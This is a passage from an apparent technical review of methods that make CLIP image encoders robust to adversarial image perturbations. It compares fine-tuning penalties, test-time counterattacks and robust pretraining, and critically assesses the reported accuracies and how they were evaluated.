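$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

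For each attacked image, PMG-AFT penalizes the divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of the original CLIP. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Another term penalizes the divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions on the attacked image and its predictions on the clean image.

The original CLIP model's probabilities carry more information than a label. A picture of a tiger is labeled only "tiger", but CLIP might also give 6% to "tiger cat" and almost nothing to "teapot". A fine-tuned model that reproduces these probabilities preserves some of what CLIP learned about how the classes are related.

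The original model's predictions on attacked images can be useful even though that model isn't robust, because the attack targets the fine-tuned model, and a perturbation built for one model often does less harm to another.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, and tested it on 15 other datasets. Average robust accuracy was 5.0 points higher than with TeCoA, and clean accuracy was 8.7 points higher. They also found that adversarial fine-tuning without their extra terms moved the model's parameters farther from their original values than ordinary fine-tuning did, which fits the idea that robust training overwrites more of what the model had learned.

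### What each kind of matching protects

Cui and colleagues worked out how each penalty affects the representation drift $\Delta r$, the change in an image's scaled embedding. The form of feature matching they analysed penalizes $\lVert\Delta r\rVert^2$, so it penalizes drifts of the same length equally, whatever their direction.

Prediction matching depends strongly on direction. For a small drift, it comes to approximately

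$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\Vert\,p_\theta)\approx\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_{i<j}p_i\,p_j\,\big[(s_i-s_j)^\top\Delta r\big]^2$$

where $s_i$ is the embedding of candidate text $i$, $p_i$ is its probability under the original model, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The expression in square brackets is the change in the gap between the image's similarities to two texts. Each pair of texts contributes the square of this change, weighted by the product of their probabilities. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence leaves the approximation unchanged.

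Suppose the original model gives a picture 90% for "horse", 9% for "donkey" and 1% for "cow", with a temperature of 0.01. Changing the gap between "horse" and "donkey" by 0.02 then adds about 0.16 to the penalty, while the same change between "donkey" and "cow" adds only 0.002. Changing the gap between two texts that aren't candidates, such as the names of two kinds of cake, adds nothing.

This is the uneven curvature described earlier for TeCoA. The approximation is accurate only for small drifts, and the drifts in fine-tuned models are not small, so Cui and colleagues also averaged the curvature along the whole path from the original embedding to the attacked one. The averaged curvature was still concentrated in a few directions, and the measure of its spread rose only from 0.026 to 0.031.

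Feature matching covers texts that were not used in training, but it weights all feature directions equally, including those that hardly affect the image's similarity to any text. Prediction matching focuses on the texts in the candidate list to which the original model assigned high probability for the image.

To compare the two fairly, Cui and colleagues used them in the same training recipe, on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The last row of the table is their own penalty, TRAG. The accuracies are averages over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The last two columns compare outputs on attacked images from the 15 other datasets with the original model's outputs on clean images.

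| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Squared drift | KL divergence of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 58.7% | 34.4% | 0.209 | 1.127 |
| Prediction matching | 54.8% | 34.9% | 0.346 | 1.073 |
| Both | 58.7% | 34.4% | 0.207 | 1.091 |
| TRAG | 59.6% | 35.1% | 0.271 | 0.995 |

Feature matching was almost four points better on clean images and half a point worse under attack. Combining the two gained practically nothing.

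The difference was much larger in LLaVA, which doesn't use class names. Cui and colleagues scored its captions for COCO photographs with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. On clean images, the encoder from FARE scored 115.7, TeCoA's scored 101.9 and PMG-AFT's scored 93.1, so PMG-AFT's matching of predictions over ImageNet classes preserved little of the information needed for captioning. Under an attack at 2/255, FARE scored 92.5 and the other two scored between 51 and 54.

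### Penalty directions from the text encoder

Textual response-aware guidance (TRAG) is a compromise that penalizes drift in every direction where meaning is likely to vary, not just along the differences between the candidate texts. Cui and colleagues found these directions by examining how the text encoder responds to small changes in its input.

1. Choose a set of known texts as anchors. In the main experiments these are the 1,000 ImageNet class names.
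2. For each anchor $j$, calculate how its text embedding responds when the vectors that represent its words change slightly. The derivatives form a matrix $J_j$.
3. Assume that the input changes are random and equally likely in all directions. The responses then have the covariance $K_j=J_jJ_j^\top/n_j$, where $n_j$ is the number of word pieces in the anchor.
4. Take the matrix square root, $W_j=\sqrt{K_j}$, as the shape of the penalty for that anchor.
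5. For each training image, average these matrices, giving more weight to anchors that the original CLIP finds similar to the clean image. Rescale the result so that its total weight equals the number of dimensions, and call it $M_x$.

The full training loss is then

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\lambda\,\Delta r^\top M_x\,\Delta r$$

with $\lambda=15$. With $M_x$ equal to the identity matrix, the second term would be plain feature matching.

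The square root comes from a theorem about how to divide a limited total penalty. Suppose the text embedding varies in just two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, and the penalty weights must add up to 2. For a fixed penalty, drift in each direction can change a similarity gap, and the square of that change is at most the direction's variance divided by its weight. The aim is to minimize the sum of these two maximums.

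With variances of 9 and 1 and weights that sum to 2, equal weights give a total of $9/1+1/1=10$. Weights proportional to the variances, 1.8 and 0.2, also give $5+5=10$. Weights proportional to the square roots of the variances, 1.5 and 0.5, give $6+2=8$, the lowest possible total. The best penalty therefore favours the directions where meaning varies most, but less strongly than weights proportional to the variances would.

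The assumption in step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. A random nudge to the vector for "horse" doesn't correspond to any real word, so the responses may not match differences between real classes. Cui and colleagues checked this by comparing each penalty matrix with the way class texts vary in 13 datasets. On a scale where 1 means the same shape, TRAG's match was closer but still loose, averaging 0.281 compared with 0.149 for prediction matching.

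The ablations suggest that the details of the penalty matter less than its general form. Using one averaged matrix for every image gave 58.9% clean and 34.7% robust accuracy, so adapting the penalty to each image added only 0.7 and 0.4 points. Assigning the matrices to the wrong anchors gave 58.8% and 34.8%. Using only the ten CIFAR-10 class names as anchors still beat all the earlier methods in the comparison. Using 20,100 names instead of 1,000 raised clean accuracy but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

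These differences are small but probably not due to chance, because TRAG's average accuracies had standard deviations of just 0.02 and 0.04 points over five training runs. TRAG also adds little computing time. Preparing the matrices took about six minutes, and training took 4.1 hours on two graphics cards, almost the same as TeCoA.

TRAG's lead over earlier methods also has other causes. TRAG was 5.8 points more robust than FARE, but plain feature matching came within 0.7 points of TRAG when trained with the same recipe. Most of the lead over FARE must therefore come from the added classification loss and other changes in training.

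The published averages also include ImageNet, where the classes were seen in training and TRAG did especially well. Without ImageNet, TRAG averages 58.8% on clean images, compared with 57.1% for FARE, the best earlier method on such images, and TRAG's lead shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.7. FARE kept more clean accuracy than TRAG on dishes, flowers, aircraft and car models, with 48.7% against 45.3% on car models. ImageNet has few classes like these, and a penalty that treats all directions equally may be safer for them.

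### Captions instead of class names

Training on richer texts is another way to protect more relationships. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* proposes QT-AFT, which uses a vision-language model to describe every ImageNet image in about 50 words. The training loss adds FARE's distance to a contrastive loss that pulls the attacked image closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The attack maximizes this combined loss.

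An attack on the class name lowered the average similarity between images and their class texts from 0.285 to 0.120, but lowered the similarity between images and their captions only from 0.313 to 0.203. QT-AFT's attack lowered the caption similarity to 0.091. Training against this attack should therefore protect more than the object's name.

The most telling test replaced the captions with class names and kept the rest of the method. These are averages over 16 datasets outside the fine-tuning data, under AutoAttack at 4/255:

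| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FARE alone | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE's distance plus class names | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| FARE's distance plus captions | 51.6% | 25.8% |

Captions improved both accuracies, while class names raised robustness slightly at some cost on clean images.

It is less clear which words in the captions matter. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy to 24.3%, and the researchers concluded that descriptive words help with unseen classes. But keeping only the nouns, which also removes adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%.

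Removing all the nouns from the captions raised robust accuracy on textures from 14.6% to 20.8%. This makes sense because texture classes are named with adjectives like "striped", but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers report testing on 1,000 images per dataset, yet every texture accuracy they give for the caption variants matches a whole number of correct images out of 96. They probably tested on 96 texture images, in which case the gain is six images.

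With a larger CLIP model, QT-AFT had higher average clean accuracy than FARE (57.2% vs. 54.5%) but lower average robust accuracy (24.7% vs. 25.5%). The lower robust average is due to one two-class dataset of medical tissue images, on which FARE scored 48.0% both with and without an attack, as a model would if it gave every image the same answer. Without that dataset, QT-AFT's average robust accuracy would be higher than FARE's (24.3% vs. 23.5%).

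### Pairs of images and texts from the web

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces ImageNet with a million image-text pairs from the web. Its method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's original training on these pairs, but with attacked images. For each batch of 256 pairs, it searches for perturbations that jointly maximize the contrastive loss, then updates the image encoder. The fuller version adds a feature term and a prediction term.

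Those two terms behaved differently on web data and on ImageNet. These results are averages over 14 datasets, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 1/255:

| Added terms | Web pairs, clean | Web pairs, robust | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 34.9% | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| Prediction matching | 53.9% | 37.4% | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| Feature matching | 57.5% | 35.0% | 52.3% | 32.9% |
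| Both | 55.8% | 37.7% | 54.2% | 33.9% |

With web pairs, feature matching helped on clean images and prediction matching helped under attack, much as in the experiment by Cui and colleagues. With TeCoA, prediction matching helped in both cases, while feature matching did little.

That last result seems to contradict Cui and colleagues, who also combined feature matching with TeCoA's loss and found it much better than prediction matching on clean images. But the feature terms differ. Xing and colleagues compare the attacked image's embedding with both the original model's embedding of the same attacked image, which the perturbation may already have displaced, and the fine-tuned model's embedding of the clean image. Cui and colleagues compare it with the original model's embedding of the clean image. They also weight the term at 15, while Xing and colleagues weight it at 1.

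AdvFLYP changes the loss, the texts and the images together, but Xing and colleagues tested variants that roughly separate their effects. PMG-AFT, trained on ImageNet with class names, had a robustness of 33.9%. Switching it to a contrastive loss lowered this to 33.3%. Using generated captions for the ImageNet images and adding the feature term raised it to 36.9%, and using web images with their own texts raised it to 37.7%. Most of the improvement came with the captions, which agrees with the results for QT-AFT.

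Web data reduced the model's dependence on ImageNet. Under PGD, PMG-AFT had 39.4% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 31.2% for AdvFLYP. AdvFLYP did slightly better, with 20.6% against 19.7%, on four other datasets that show ImageNet classes in unusual styles or settings (one also includes other classes).

To measure the damage from fine-tuning without any attack, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 clean images and tested it on the same 14 datasets. Average accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.5% after fine-tuning on ImageNet images and was 62.1% after fine-tuning on image-text pairs from the web. TeCoA's clean accuracy on these datasets was 51.4%, so ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet explains only a small part of its drop in accuracy.

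### Soft targets, class texts and attention

AGFT removes the labels from the classification loss. The target for an attacked image is instead the original CLIP's predictions on the clean image, adjusted with a temperature, according to Cui and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the method. If the original model gives a picture 80% for "horse" and 15% for "donkey", the fine-tuned model should give roughly the same probabilities when the picture is attacked. Up to a constant, this is prediction matching without TeCoA's loss.

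In a comparison at 2/255, AGFT was the most robust method apart from TRAG, with 33.6% robust accuracy and 56.4% clean accuracy, compared with 26.3% and 49.2% for TeCoA. AGFT's clean accuracy on ImageNet was 59.9%, slightly below the original CLIP's 61.9%, so the gain didn't come from learning the training classes better. But AGFT did no better than TeCoA when used in LLaVA, where its COCO captions scored 102.9 on clean images and 54.7 under attack. A model can keep most of CLIP's classifications and still lose much of the other information in the embedding.

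Some methods change the class texts. Like LAAT, TIMA moves the text embeddings of different classes farther apart. It also requires a margin between classes that depends on the distance between their texts, and adds penalties that keep the new embeddings similar to the original ones. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* builds its attacks from several generated descriptions of a class instead of a single template, so the perturbation has to disrupt more than one wording.

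Changing the text embeddings can easily do harm. When Xing and colleagues let AdvFLYP update the text encoder as well as the image encoder, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.7% to 33.9% and clean accuracy from 55.8% to 53.8%. The attack alters only the images, so changing the text embeddings mostly disturbs relationships that were already correct. TIMA's penalty on such changes is therefore probably important.

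TGA-ZSR uses attention maps, which show the regions of an image that respond most to the text of the correct class. It penalizes differences between the fine-tuned model's attention map for an attacked image and the map from the original CLIP. If the original model recognizes a dog by its head, the fine-tuned model should still attend to the head after an attack. The penalty preserves which regions CLIP attends to, but it does not directly preserve how CLIP relates the image to other texts.

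Other methods align structures larger than single embeddings. Of two 2025 papers by Dong and colleagues, one aligns regions along the path an attack takes, and the other aligns subspaces of images and texts.

### Gains in other groups' experiments

Authors usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so replications by other groups are valuable. Xing and colleagues, Cui and colleagues and the QT-AFT researchers each retrained several of these methods on ImageNet. They used budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 respectively. Each cell in the table gives the change in average clean accuracy, then in average robust accuracy, in points. The averages exclude ImageNet.

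| Comparison | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE against TeCoA | +8.1, −11.2 | +8.3, +3.2 | +7.0, +0.6 |
| PMG-AFT against TeCoA | +2.9, +1.7 | +4.8, +5.5 | −0.2, +1.8 |
| TGA-ZSR against TeCoA | +1.9, −32.1 | +2.6, +2.2 | +7.8, −11.5 |
| QT-AFT against FARE | not tested | −1.0, +0.5 | +1.3, +3.4 |

Only the QT-AFT result at 4/255 comes from a method's own creators.

The best-supported finding is that feature matching preserves clean accuracy on unseen classes, with all three groups finding a gain of seven or eight points over TeCoA. FARE's robustness varied much more across groups. Its poor result at 1/255 may be due to weak training attacks, because Xing and colleagues report using only two PGD steps during fine-tuning instead of the original method's ten. At the start of training, the fine-tuned and original encoders are identical, so the distance the attack tries to increase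 is zero and has no gradient at the clean image. Two steps may then be too few to find a harmful perturbation. When Cui and colleagues trained and tested both methods at 1/255, FARE and TeCoA were about equally robust, at 38.7% and 38.4%.

Prediction matching made the model more robust in all three experiments, though by less than two points in two of them. Its effect on clean accuracy was less reliable and disappeared at 4/255.

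The evidence that attention improves robustness is contradictory. Xing and colleagues found that TGA-ZSR was 37.9% accurate under ten steps of PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, no better than an undefended CLIP. A model that resists PGD but fails against AutoAttack usually has gradients that mislead PGD. Yet Cui and colleagues measured 37.7% at the same budget with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The other two attacks could hardly account for the whole difference, so the two groups must have trained or tested the model differently.

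Captions helped in two groups' experiments with ImageNet pictures, but QT-AFT's advantage over FARE nearly disappeared when Cui and colleagues repeated the comparison. The advantage was larger when they trained the same size of CLIP model as the original QT-AFT experiments on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. QT-AFT was then 0.6 points better than FARE on clean images and 2.5 points better under attack.

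There is less evidence that web images themselves help. Cui and colleagues trained the same CLIP model with TeCoA on ImageNet and, using a contrastive loss, on CC3M. It reached 53.4% clean and 30.2% robust accuracy with ImageNet, compared with 50.9% and 25.9% with CC3M. ImageNet is one of the 16 datasets averaged, but that can't explain the whole difference. FARE, AGFT and TRAG also did somewhat worse with CC3M. Xing and colleagues' result could still be right for the collection they used, LAION-400M, which may be more varied.

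None of the three groups tested TIMA, the enriched class descriptions or the methods of Dong and colleagues. The only results for TRAG come from its creators, though they tested it widely. With CC3M as training data, TRAG had both the highest average clean accuracy and the highest average robust accuracy of the methods they compared, on three image-text models.

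## Partial updates, test-time defences and robust pretraining

TeCoA, FARE and TRAG all retrain the whole image encoder and try to limit the damage to the clean model. Alternatives include changing only a small part of the encoder, leaving it unchanged but processing each image at test time, and training it on attacked images from the start, so that there is no clean model to damage. All three have produced better clean accuracy than full fine-tuning, but much of the evidence that the first two are robust seems to come from attacks that were not designed to counter the defence.

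### Which layers make a fine-tuned model robust

To find which layers make a fine-tuned encoder robust, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, replaced the layers of an undefended CLIP one after another, starting at the input, with the corresponding layers of a FARE model. On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, the original CLIP's robust accuracy at 4/255 was 0%. Replacing the first layer, which turns small patches of pixels into vectors, raised it to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention module too, where the patches first exchange information, raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little.

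On datasets less like ImageNet, the deeper layers hurt performance. On flower images, for example, both clean and robust accuracy fell as more of the FARE model was used. This fits the earlier account of representation drift.

Fine-tuning had made the first layer more sensitive to broad shapes and less sensitive to fine detail, which perturbations often exploit. It had also made the first attention module almost unresponsive to the input image. The module's outputs for a plain white image and for 500 random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

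### R-Adapt

R-Adapt, the method that Nie and colleagues built on this diagnosis, imitates both changes and keeps all of CLIP's weights frozen.

1. A filter blurs the image slightly. It splits the image into spatial frequencies and multiplies each one by $\exp(-D^2/2D_0^2)$, where $D$ is the frequency and $D_0$ is usually 40. A pattern that repeats 40 times across the image keeps 61% of its strength, and one that repeats 80 times keeps 14%.
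2. A fixed array $A$, the anchor, partly or wholly replaces the output $h$ of the first attention module. The new output is $\alpha A+\beta h$.

R-Adapt uses the same anchor for every image. The simplest version uses CLIP's response to a white image as the anchor, and a second version uses a fine-tuned model's response. The third, R-Adapt+, starts from CLIP's response and adjusts it by training on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images, with $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$.

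In the version that borrows FARE's anchor, $\beta$ is 0, so the module's output doesn't depend on the image at all. The picture reaches the later layers only through the connection that bypasses the module. Even so, the model keeps most of its clean accuracy. These are averages over 16 datasets, including ImageNet, with one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks at 4/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
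|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, CLIP's own anchor | 66.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, FARE's anchor | 64.5% | 55.6% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 57.2% |

R-Adapt+ lost 2.8 points of clean accuracy on average, but about nine points on dishes (from 90.8% to 81.5%) and on satellite images (from 54.8% to 45.6%). The blur probably reduces accuracy more where classes differ in texture.

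The robust accuracies are harder to believe, because Nie and colleagues don't say whether they computed the attacks through the filter and the anchor, and several of their results suggest that they didn't.

- FARE lost only 3.4 points under attack. In the QT-AFT researchers' test of a larger CLIP model, FARE fell from 54.5% to 25.5% under AutoAttack at the same budget.
- TeCoA was 48.7% accurate under PGD at 1/255 and 48.4% at 4/255. Quadrupling the budget of an attack aimed at TeCoA should cost far more than 0.3 points.
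- The filter alone raised CLIP's robust accuracy on Caltech256 from 0% to 57.5%. An attacker can differentiate through a fixed blur as if it were one more layer, and it is hard to see how it could then protect so well.

All three results would make sense if the attacks targeted the original CLIP and the other models only received the resulting images. In that case, the transplant experiment would have identified the layers that block perturbations built for another model, which is a weaker finding than identifying the source of robustness. Until someone attacks R-Adapt+ directly, 57.2% is best treated as an upper limit.

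### A second CLIP as teacher

Perturbations built for one CLIP model can do little harm to another. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) attacked several undefended CLIP models at 1/255 and tested the resulting images on undefended CLIP models with different architectures. On several datasets, the accuracy of ViT-B/32 dropped by no more than 20%. Fu and colleagues call this proxy robustness. An attack aimed at the second model would still succeed, so this is not robustness in the usual sense.

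It does make the second model a useful teacher. Training a robust teacher from scratch takes a lot of compute, but this one needs no adversarial training. The procedure attacks the first model, obtains the teacher's class probabilities for the attacked images, and trains the first model to reproduce them so that it becomes robust. PMG-AFT works similarly, but its teacher has the same architecture as the model under attack, so the perturbations should mislead the teacher more.

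On its own, this procedure overfitted to the training data, and clean accuracy on dishes fell from 75% to 61%. Fu and colleagues therefore divided the training into two phases:

1. At a low learning rate, the model learns to give the teacher's clean-image predictions when it sees attacked images. The program keeps a running average of the model's weights.
2. At a higher learning rate, the model learns from the teacher's predictions on attacked images. Each pass through the data starts from an equal mix of the current weights and the average from the first phase.

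They report better clean and robust accuracy than earlier fine-tuning methods on 15 datasets. The method needs no robust teacher, but it is still full fine-tuning and does not protect the encoder's weights from change.

### Counterattacks at test time

Test-time defences alter the image before the model classifies it and leave the weights unchanged. They need no training set, so they don't divide classes into seen and unseen.

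Most of the later work builds on test-time counterattack (TTC), which Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) introduced in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. TTC relies on an oddity they call false stability. When they added a little random noise to a PGD-attacked image, its embedding moved less than a clean image's did. With stronger noise, the attacked image's embedding moved disproportionately far.

For each image $x$ that arrives, TTC does the following.

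1. Add random noise $n$ of up to 4/255 to every pixel value and measure how far the embedding $f$ moves relative to its length: $\tau=\lVert f(x+n)-f(x)\rVert/\lVert f(x)\rVert$.
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise left in.
3. Otherwise, counterattack. Starting from the noise, take a few PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from $f(x)$, with a total change of at most 4/255 per pixel value.
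4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving the later ones more weight, then add the result to the image and classify it.

With two steps, the last perturbation gets 87% of the weight. Without the random start, the counterattack would have no gradient to follow, and the same is true of FARE's attack at the start of training.

The defender doesn't know the label, so the counterattack only moves the image away from where the attacker left it, without steering it towards the right class. This can only hurt when the image is clean, which is why step 2 matters.

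Xing and colleagues tested TTC on 16 datasets with ten steps of PGD. At 1/255, it raised CLIP's average robust accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy only from 61.5% to 59.8%. Random noise alone achieved 3.9% robust accuracy, so the gain comes mainly from the counterattack. At 4/255, with five counterattack steps instead of two, robust accuracy was 20.6% and clean accuracy fell to 56.0%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 34.0%.

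This is a problem in practice because a defender doesn't know the attacker's budget and so can't choose the number of steps to suit it. Raising the threshold for $\tau$ from 0.2 to 0.4 involved a similar trade-off, increasing robust accuracy at 1/255 to 44.5% but reducing clean accuracy to 47.8%.

### Refinements of TTC

Later methods try to judge better how much correction each image needs. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DOC, which adds a random component at right angles to the gradient in each counterattack step so the search covers more directions. DOC also averages the stability test over several noisy copies and scales the counterattack gradually instead of switching it on or off. In an ablation, the wider search alone raised average robust accuracy at 4/255 from 21.4% to 31.8%, and the better stability test alone raised clean accuracy from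 55.7% to 58.2%.

*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) presents MAC, which makes several altered copies of the image, with small shifts, blurs and colour changes. It counterattacks each copy in proportion to how unstable that copy's embedding is, then averages the class scores across the copies. The copies help because the attacker perturbed only the original, and some alterations weaken the perturbation.

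Other methods compare how far an image's embedding moves under weak and strong noise. Brahma and Biswas, in *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, use the relative change between the two to detect attacked images, and average the embeddings of about ten noisy copies to get a steadier reference point. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) uses a similar comparison to decide how strongly to correct each image, and keeps the same settings across datasets and budgets.

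The next table compares three of these methods with TTC at a perturbation budget of 4/255, using results from the papers that introduced the three methods. The attack was PGD, with ten steps in the first two rows and 100 in the third.

| New method | Test | TTC, clean | TTC, robust | New method, clean | New method, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOC | 16 datasets | 55.6% | 21.2% | 58.3% | 31.0% |
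| Brahma and Biswas | 15 datasets | 60.1% | 21.5% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| MAC | Caltech101 | 90.5% | 26.3% | 90.9% | 80.6% |

The original CLIP's clean accuracy was 61.5% on the 16 datasets and 64.4% on the 15, so DOC and the method of Brahma and Biswas each lowered it by between three and four points. DOC's results under AutoAttack are uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues give an average of 17.1% in a chart and 25.9% in a table for what appears to be the same test.

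### When the attacker knows about the defence

In the usual test of these methods, the attacker perturbs images to fool plain CLIP, and the defence then processes the perturbed images. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), which proposes another way to decide when to intervene, argues that this is realistic because attackers can download CLIP but don't know what a particular user has added to it. That may be true of many attackers, but any security that depends on this secrecy is lost once an attacker learns which defence is in use, and all these methods are public.

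The usual test also makes comparisons with fine-tuning unfair. Xing and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the deployed model's weights but not what happens at test time. The attacker therefore knows all of TeCoA's defence, which is in its weights, but none of TTC's, so the attack on TTC targets an undefended CLIP. Their main comparison, which gives TTC 39.2% and TeCoA 26.5%, has this problem.

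Brahma and Biswas's results show how misleading an uninformed attack can be. On CIFAR-10, their method was 46.3% accurate under 100 steps of PGD at 1/255, but 77.8% accurate under ten steps at 4/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because an attacker with the larger budget may use any perturbation that the smaller one allows. The likely explanation is that a bigger perturbation, built without regard to the defence, is easier to detect. MAC may show a milder form of the same effect, since its accuracy on Caltech101 fell by only 1.4 points when the attack went from one step at 1/255 to 100 steps at 4/255.

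An informed attacker would include the defence in the calculation. If $\varphi(x')$ is the image after the counterattack, the attack maximizes $L(f(\varphi(x')),y)$ instead of $L(f(x'),y)$. Xing and colleagues explain how to do this for TTC by approximating the counterattack with a single gradient step:

$$\varphi(x')\approx x'+\delta_0+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\lVert f(x'+\delta_0)-f(x')\rVert$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the random noise and $\eta$ is the step size. The attacker can differentiate through this expression and run PGD as usual, averaging over several draws of the noise if necessary. Xing and colleagues say this attack may break TTC, but give no results for it.

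An attacker could also exploit the stability test. TTC doesn't counterattack when $\tau$ is 0.2 or more, so the attacker could look for a perturbation that misleads CLIP but leaves the embedding sensitive to noise. TTC would then add only random noise, which gives almost no protection.

Test-time defences for ordinary image classifiers have generally done poorly against attacks designed to get around them. Xing and colleagues cite earlier research showing this, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in earlier defences. Neither group's main experiments include an attacker who knows about the defence. CLIP's embeddings might make its defences harder to circumvent, but confirming this would require a direct test, which the robust accuracies in the table above don't provide.

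### Adversarial training from the start

The third approach avoids the drift of fine-tuning and doesn't rely on the attacker being unaware of the defence, but it takes an enormous amount of computation. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the beginning. The training data is DataComp-1B, about a billion image-text pairs from the web, with half of the captions replaced by generated ones. The attack perturbs images so that they match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to match them to the right ones. The text encoder was trained beforehand on clean data and stays frozen.

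To save computing time, most of the training uses small images and weak attacks:

| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Training used 5.76 billion images, counting repeats. That is more than 2,000 times as many as in two passes through ImageNet, the usual amount in Schlarmann and colleagues' fine-tuning recipe. The training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

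Wang and colleagues tested each model against two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, each with 100 steps and a budget of 4/255. The last two columns average their results for nine datasets that are not variants of ImageNet. TeCoA and FARE also used a budget of 4/255 in training.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Nine others, clean | Nine others, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 0.0% | 72.7% | 0.0% |
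| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP's clean accuracy was no better than TeCoA's. But on the other datasets, its robust accuracy was more than double that of either fine-tuned model, and its clean accuracy was about the same as the original CLIP's. When classifying car models, for example, FARE was 63.8% accurate on clean images and 12.7% under attack, while ΔCLIP reached 91.7% and 88.0%.

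The advantage carried over to LLaVA. With ΔCLIP as its encoder, LLaVA scored 120.1 for captioning clean COCO photographs and 100.1 under attack at 4/255, compared with 106.8 and 52.8 with FARE's encoder. Also training LLaVA itself on attacked images raised its accuracy on one question-answering test from 41.1% to 52.4% at 8/255. The same training failed completely when LLaVA used the original CLIP encoder.

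### Does the trade-off shrink with data?

ΔCLIP is the best evidence so far that a model can be robust on a wide range of classes and still classify clean images about as well as the original CLIP. This comparison can't establish Wang and colleagues' claim that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy little or not at all, because ΔCLIP's image encoder is about twice as large as the original CLIP's and its training data, captions and loss are all different. Testing the claim would require comparing ΔCLIP with an otherwise identical model trained without attacks. That model might well be more accurate on clean images, which would mean that adversarial training does reduce clean accuracy and that the comparison with the original CLIP hides the reduction.

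The same differences make it hard to tell whether ΔCLIP's robustness comes from the amount of data, the larger network or robust training from the start. Web data is not enough by itself, since Cui and colleagues got slightly worse results from fine-tuning on CC3M, a web dataset, than on ImageNet.

A billion web images must include many cars, dogs and flowers, so adversarial training on them makes most of the classes in these tests seen classes. Robustness to attacks on those classes no longer has to transfer from other data. Satellite images are presumably rarer on the web, and ΔCLIP did poorly on them. On EuroSAT, its accuracy was 37.8% on clean images, against 61.4% for the original CLIP, and 5.0% under attack, against 11.1% for FARE. This is only one dataset, but the result suggests that robust pretraining works mainly by reducing the number of unseen classes.

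### Choosing between the three

The next table shows one method of each kind. The accuracies are averages over different datasets and CLIP models, so only the comparison with the undefended CLIP in the same column means much.

| | R-Adapt+ | TTC | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images for adversarial training | 2,000 | None | 5.76 billion |
| Extra work per test image | One filter | Several passes through the encoder | None |
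| Clean accuracy (undefended CLIP) | 67.0% (69.8%) | 56.0% (61.5%) | 73.0% (72.7%, smaller model) |
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 57.2% | 20.6% | 56.3% |
| Attack aimed at the whole defence | Apparently not | No | Yes |

R-Adapt+ and ΔCLIP have almost the same robust accuracy, but only ΔCLIP's was measured against an attacker with full access. Few groups could afford to reproduce ΔCLIP, unlike the other two methods. However, anyone can use the trained encoder, which needs no extra computation per image beyond what its size requires.

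TTC's extra computation is modest in absolute terms, though it would matter to someone classifying millions of images. Brahma and Biswas timed TTC at 0.10 seconds per image on an older graphics card, about the same as their own method.

A test-time defence can also be added to a fine-tuned model. At 1/255, TTC raised FARE's average robust accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9% and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.1 points. For TeCoA, which had become less sensitive to small changes in the image, robust accuracy rose only from 26.5% to 29.1%. An attacker who knows about the defence might cancel these gains, but would still have to overcome the robustness from fine-tuning, which plain CLIP lacks.

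## The size of the gap on unseen classes and how to measure it

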